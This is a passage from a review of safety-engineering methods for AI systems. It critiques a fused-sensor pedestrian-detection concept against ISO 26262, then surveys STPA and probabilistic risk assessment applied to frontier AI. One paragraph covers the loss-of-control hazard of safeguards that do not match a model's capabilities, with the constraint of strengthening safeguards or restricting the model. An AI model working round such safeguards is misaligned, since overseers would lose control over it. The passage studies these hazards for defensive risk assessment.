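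A serious weakness of the comparison is that ASIL decomposition requires each channel to satisfy the safety requirement by itself, but these encoders depend on the same combining step and decoders. If each encoder independently missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the shared part lost another 1 in 10,000, the system would miss about 101 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for two fully independent channels. A conventional voter is also a shared part, but unlike a large transformer, it is simple enough for engineers to prove correct.

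The proposed implementation shares even more processing than the diagram shows. It projects the LiDAR measurements onto the camera image, fills in the gaps to create a depth map, and sends the combined data through a single vision transformer. A calibration error could therefore misalign the LiDAR data and the image before they reach the transformer. The driver's requests, including those for infotainment, also enter the same main network as the sensor data. ISO 26262 requires designers to prevent less critical functions from interfering with more critical ones, which would be hard to demonstrate when the same network processes infotainment requests and detects pedestrians.

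Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without experiments. They leave to future work how to verify that the encoders are independent, how to monitor the combining step and how to test the system after real sensor failures. A useful first experiment would count missed pedestrians with both sensors working, with one switched off, and with one supplying plausible but wrong data. The last case is probably the hardest, because the network has to discount a sensor that appears to be working.

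### STPA of general AI systems

STPA does not need a failure rate for each part, so engineers can apply it to a system whose main component they do not fully understand. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, derived unsafe control actions for a system built around a language model, and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The effort required may be modest. Mylius cites a Google pilot study on service reliability in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The study concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

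*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the hazard of safeguards that do not match the deployed model's capabilities. This hazard also affects the factory robot. Under one resulting constraint, the system must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. After a model update, for example, the factory could keep the robot behind a fence at reduced speed until it passes its tests again.

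These analyses identify hazards, constraints and possible causes, but they don't estimate probabilities. An assessor could use them to check whether a safety case has overlooked something, but not to calculate a SIL.

### Probabilistic risk assessment of general AI systems

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) estimates how likely various accidents are and how severe they would be. Nuclear engineers use it to calculate the probability of damage to a reactor core, working from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a neural network cannot easily be divided into parts like these. They therefore divide the accident scenario into steps, for example:

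P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors look for scenarios by reviewing the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, means of interacting with the world and the areas of life it could affect. They assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which range from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a spreadsheet summarises the results in a report card.

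The probabilities are largely the assessors' judgements. Assessors can draw on test results, operating data and proofs where these exist. In a team, they first estimate the probabilities separately, then compare their reasons if the estimates differ widely. The team uses the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating the risk.

Broad bands reflect the uncertainty here better than precise figures do, but errors can still multiply. If assessors underestimate each of three steps by a factor of ten, the result is too low by a factor of 1,000. The report card also shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, not their combined risk. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. However, the spreadsheet lists every scenario separately, so a careful reader could notice that the combined risk is higher.

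So far, Wisakanto and colleagues have produced a method and an early version of the spreadsheet, which was in initial user testing. They have not shown that the estimates match observed accident rates. The estimates may help a developer decide which scenario to address first, but they are not comparable to the measured failure probability of a valve. Failure models also assume that a system's behaviour under test predicts its behaviour in use.

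*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to update experts' probabilities with new test results. It warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a failure that has recently been in the news. This bias matters most when test data is scarce, because the updated estimate then stays close to the experts' original guess.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then estimates how AI changes each factor that contributes to it. A Bayesian network combines the factors. The study uses estimates from both people and language models and compares the resulting increases in risk. Language models make it much easier to produce the many numbers such a network needs. However, agreement between the two sets of estimates would be only weak evidence that either is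 right, because language models learn from much of the same published material that experts read.
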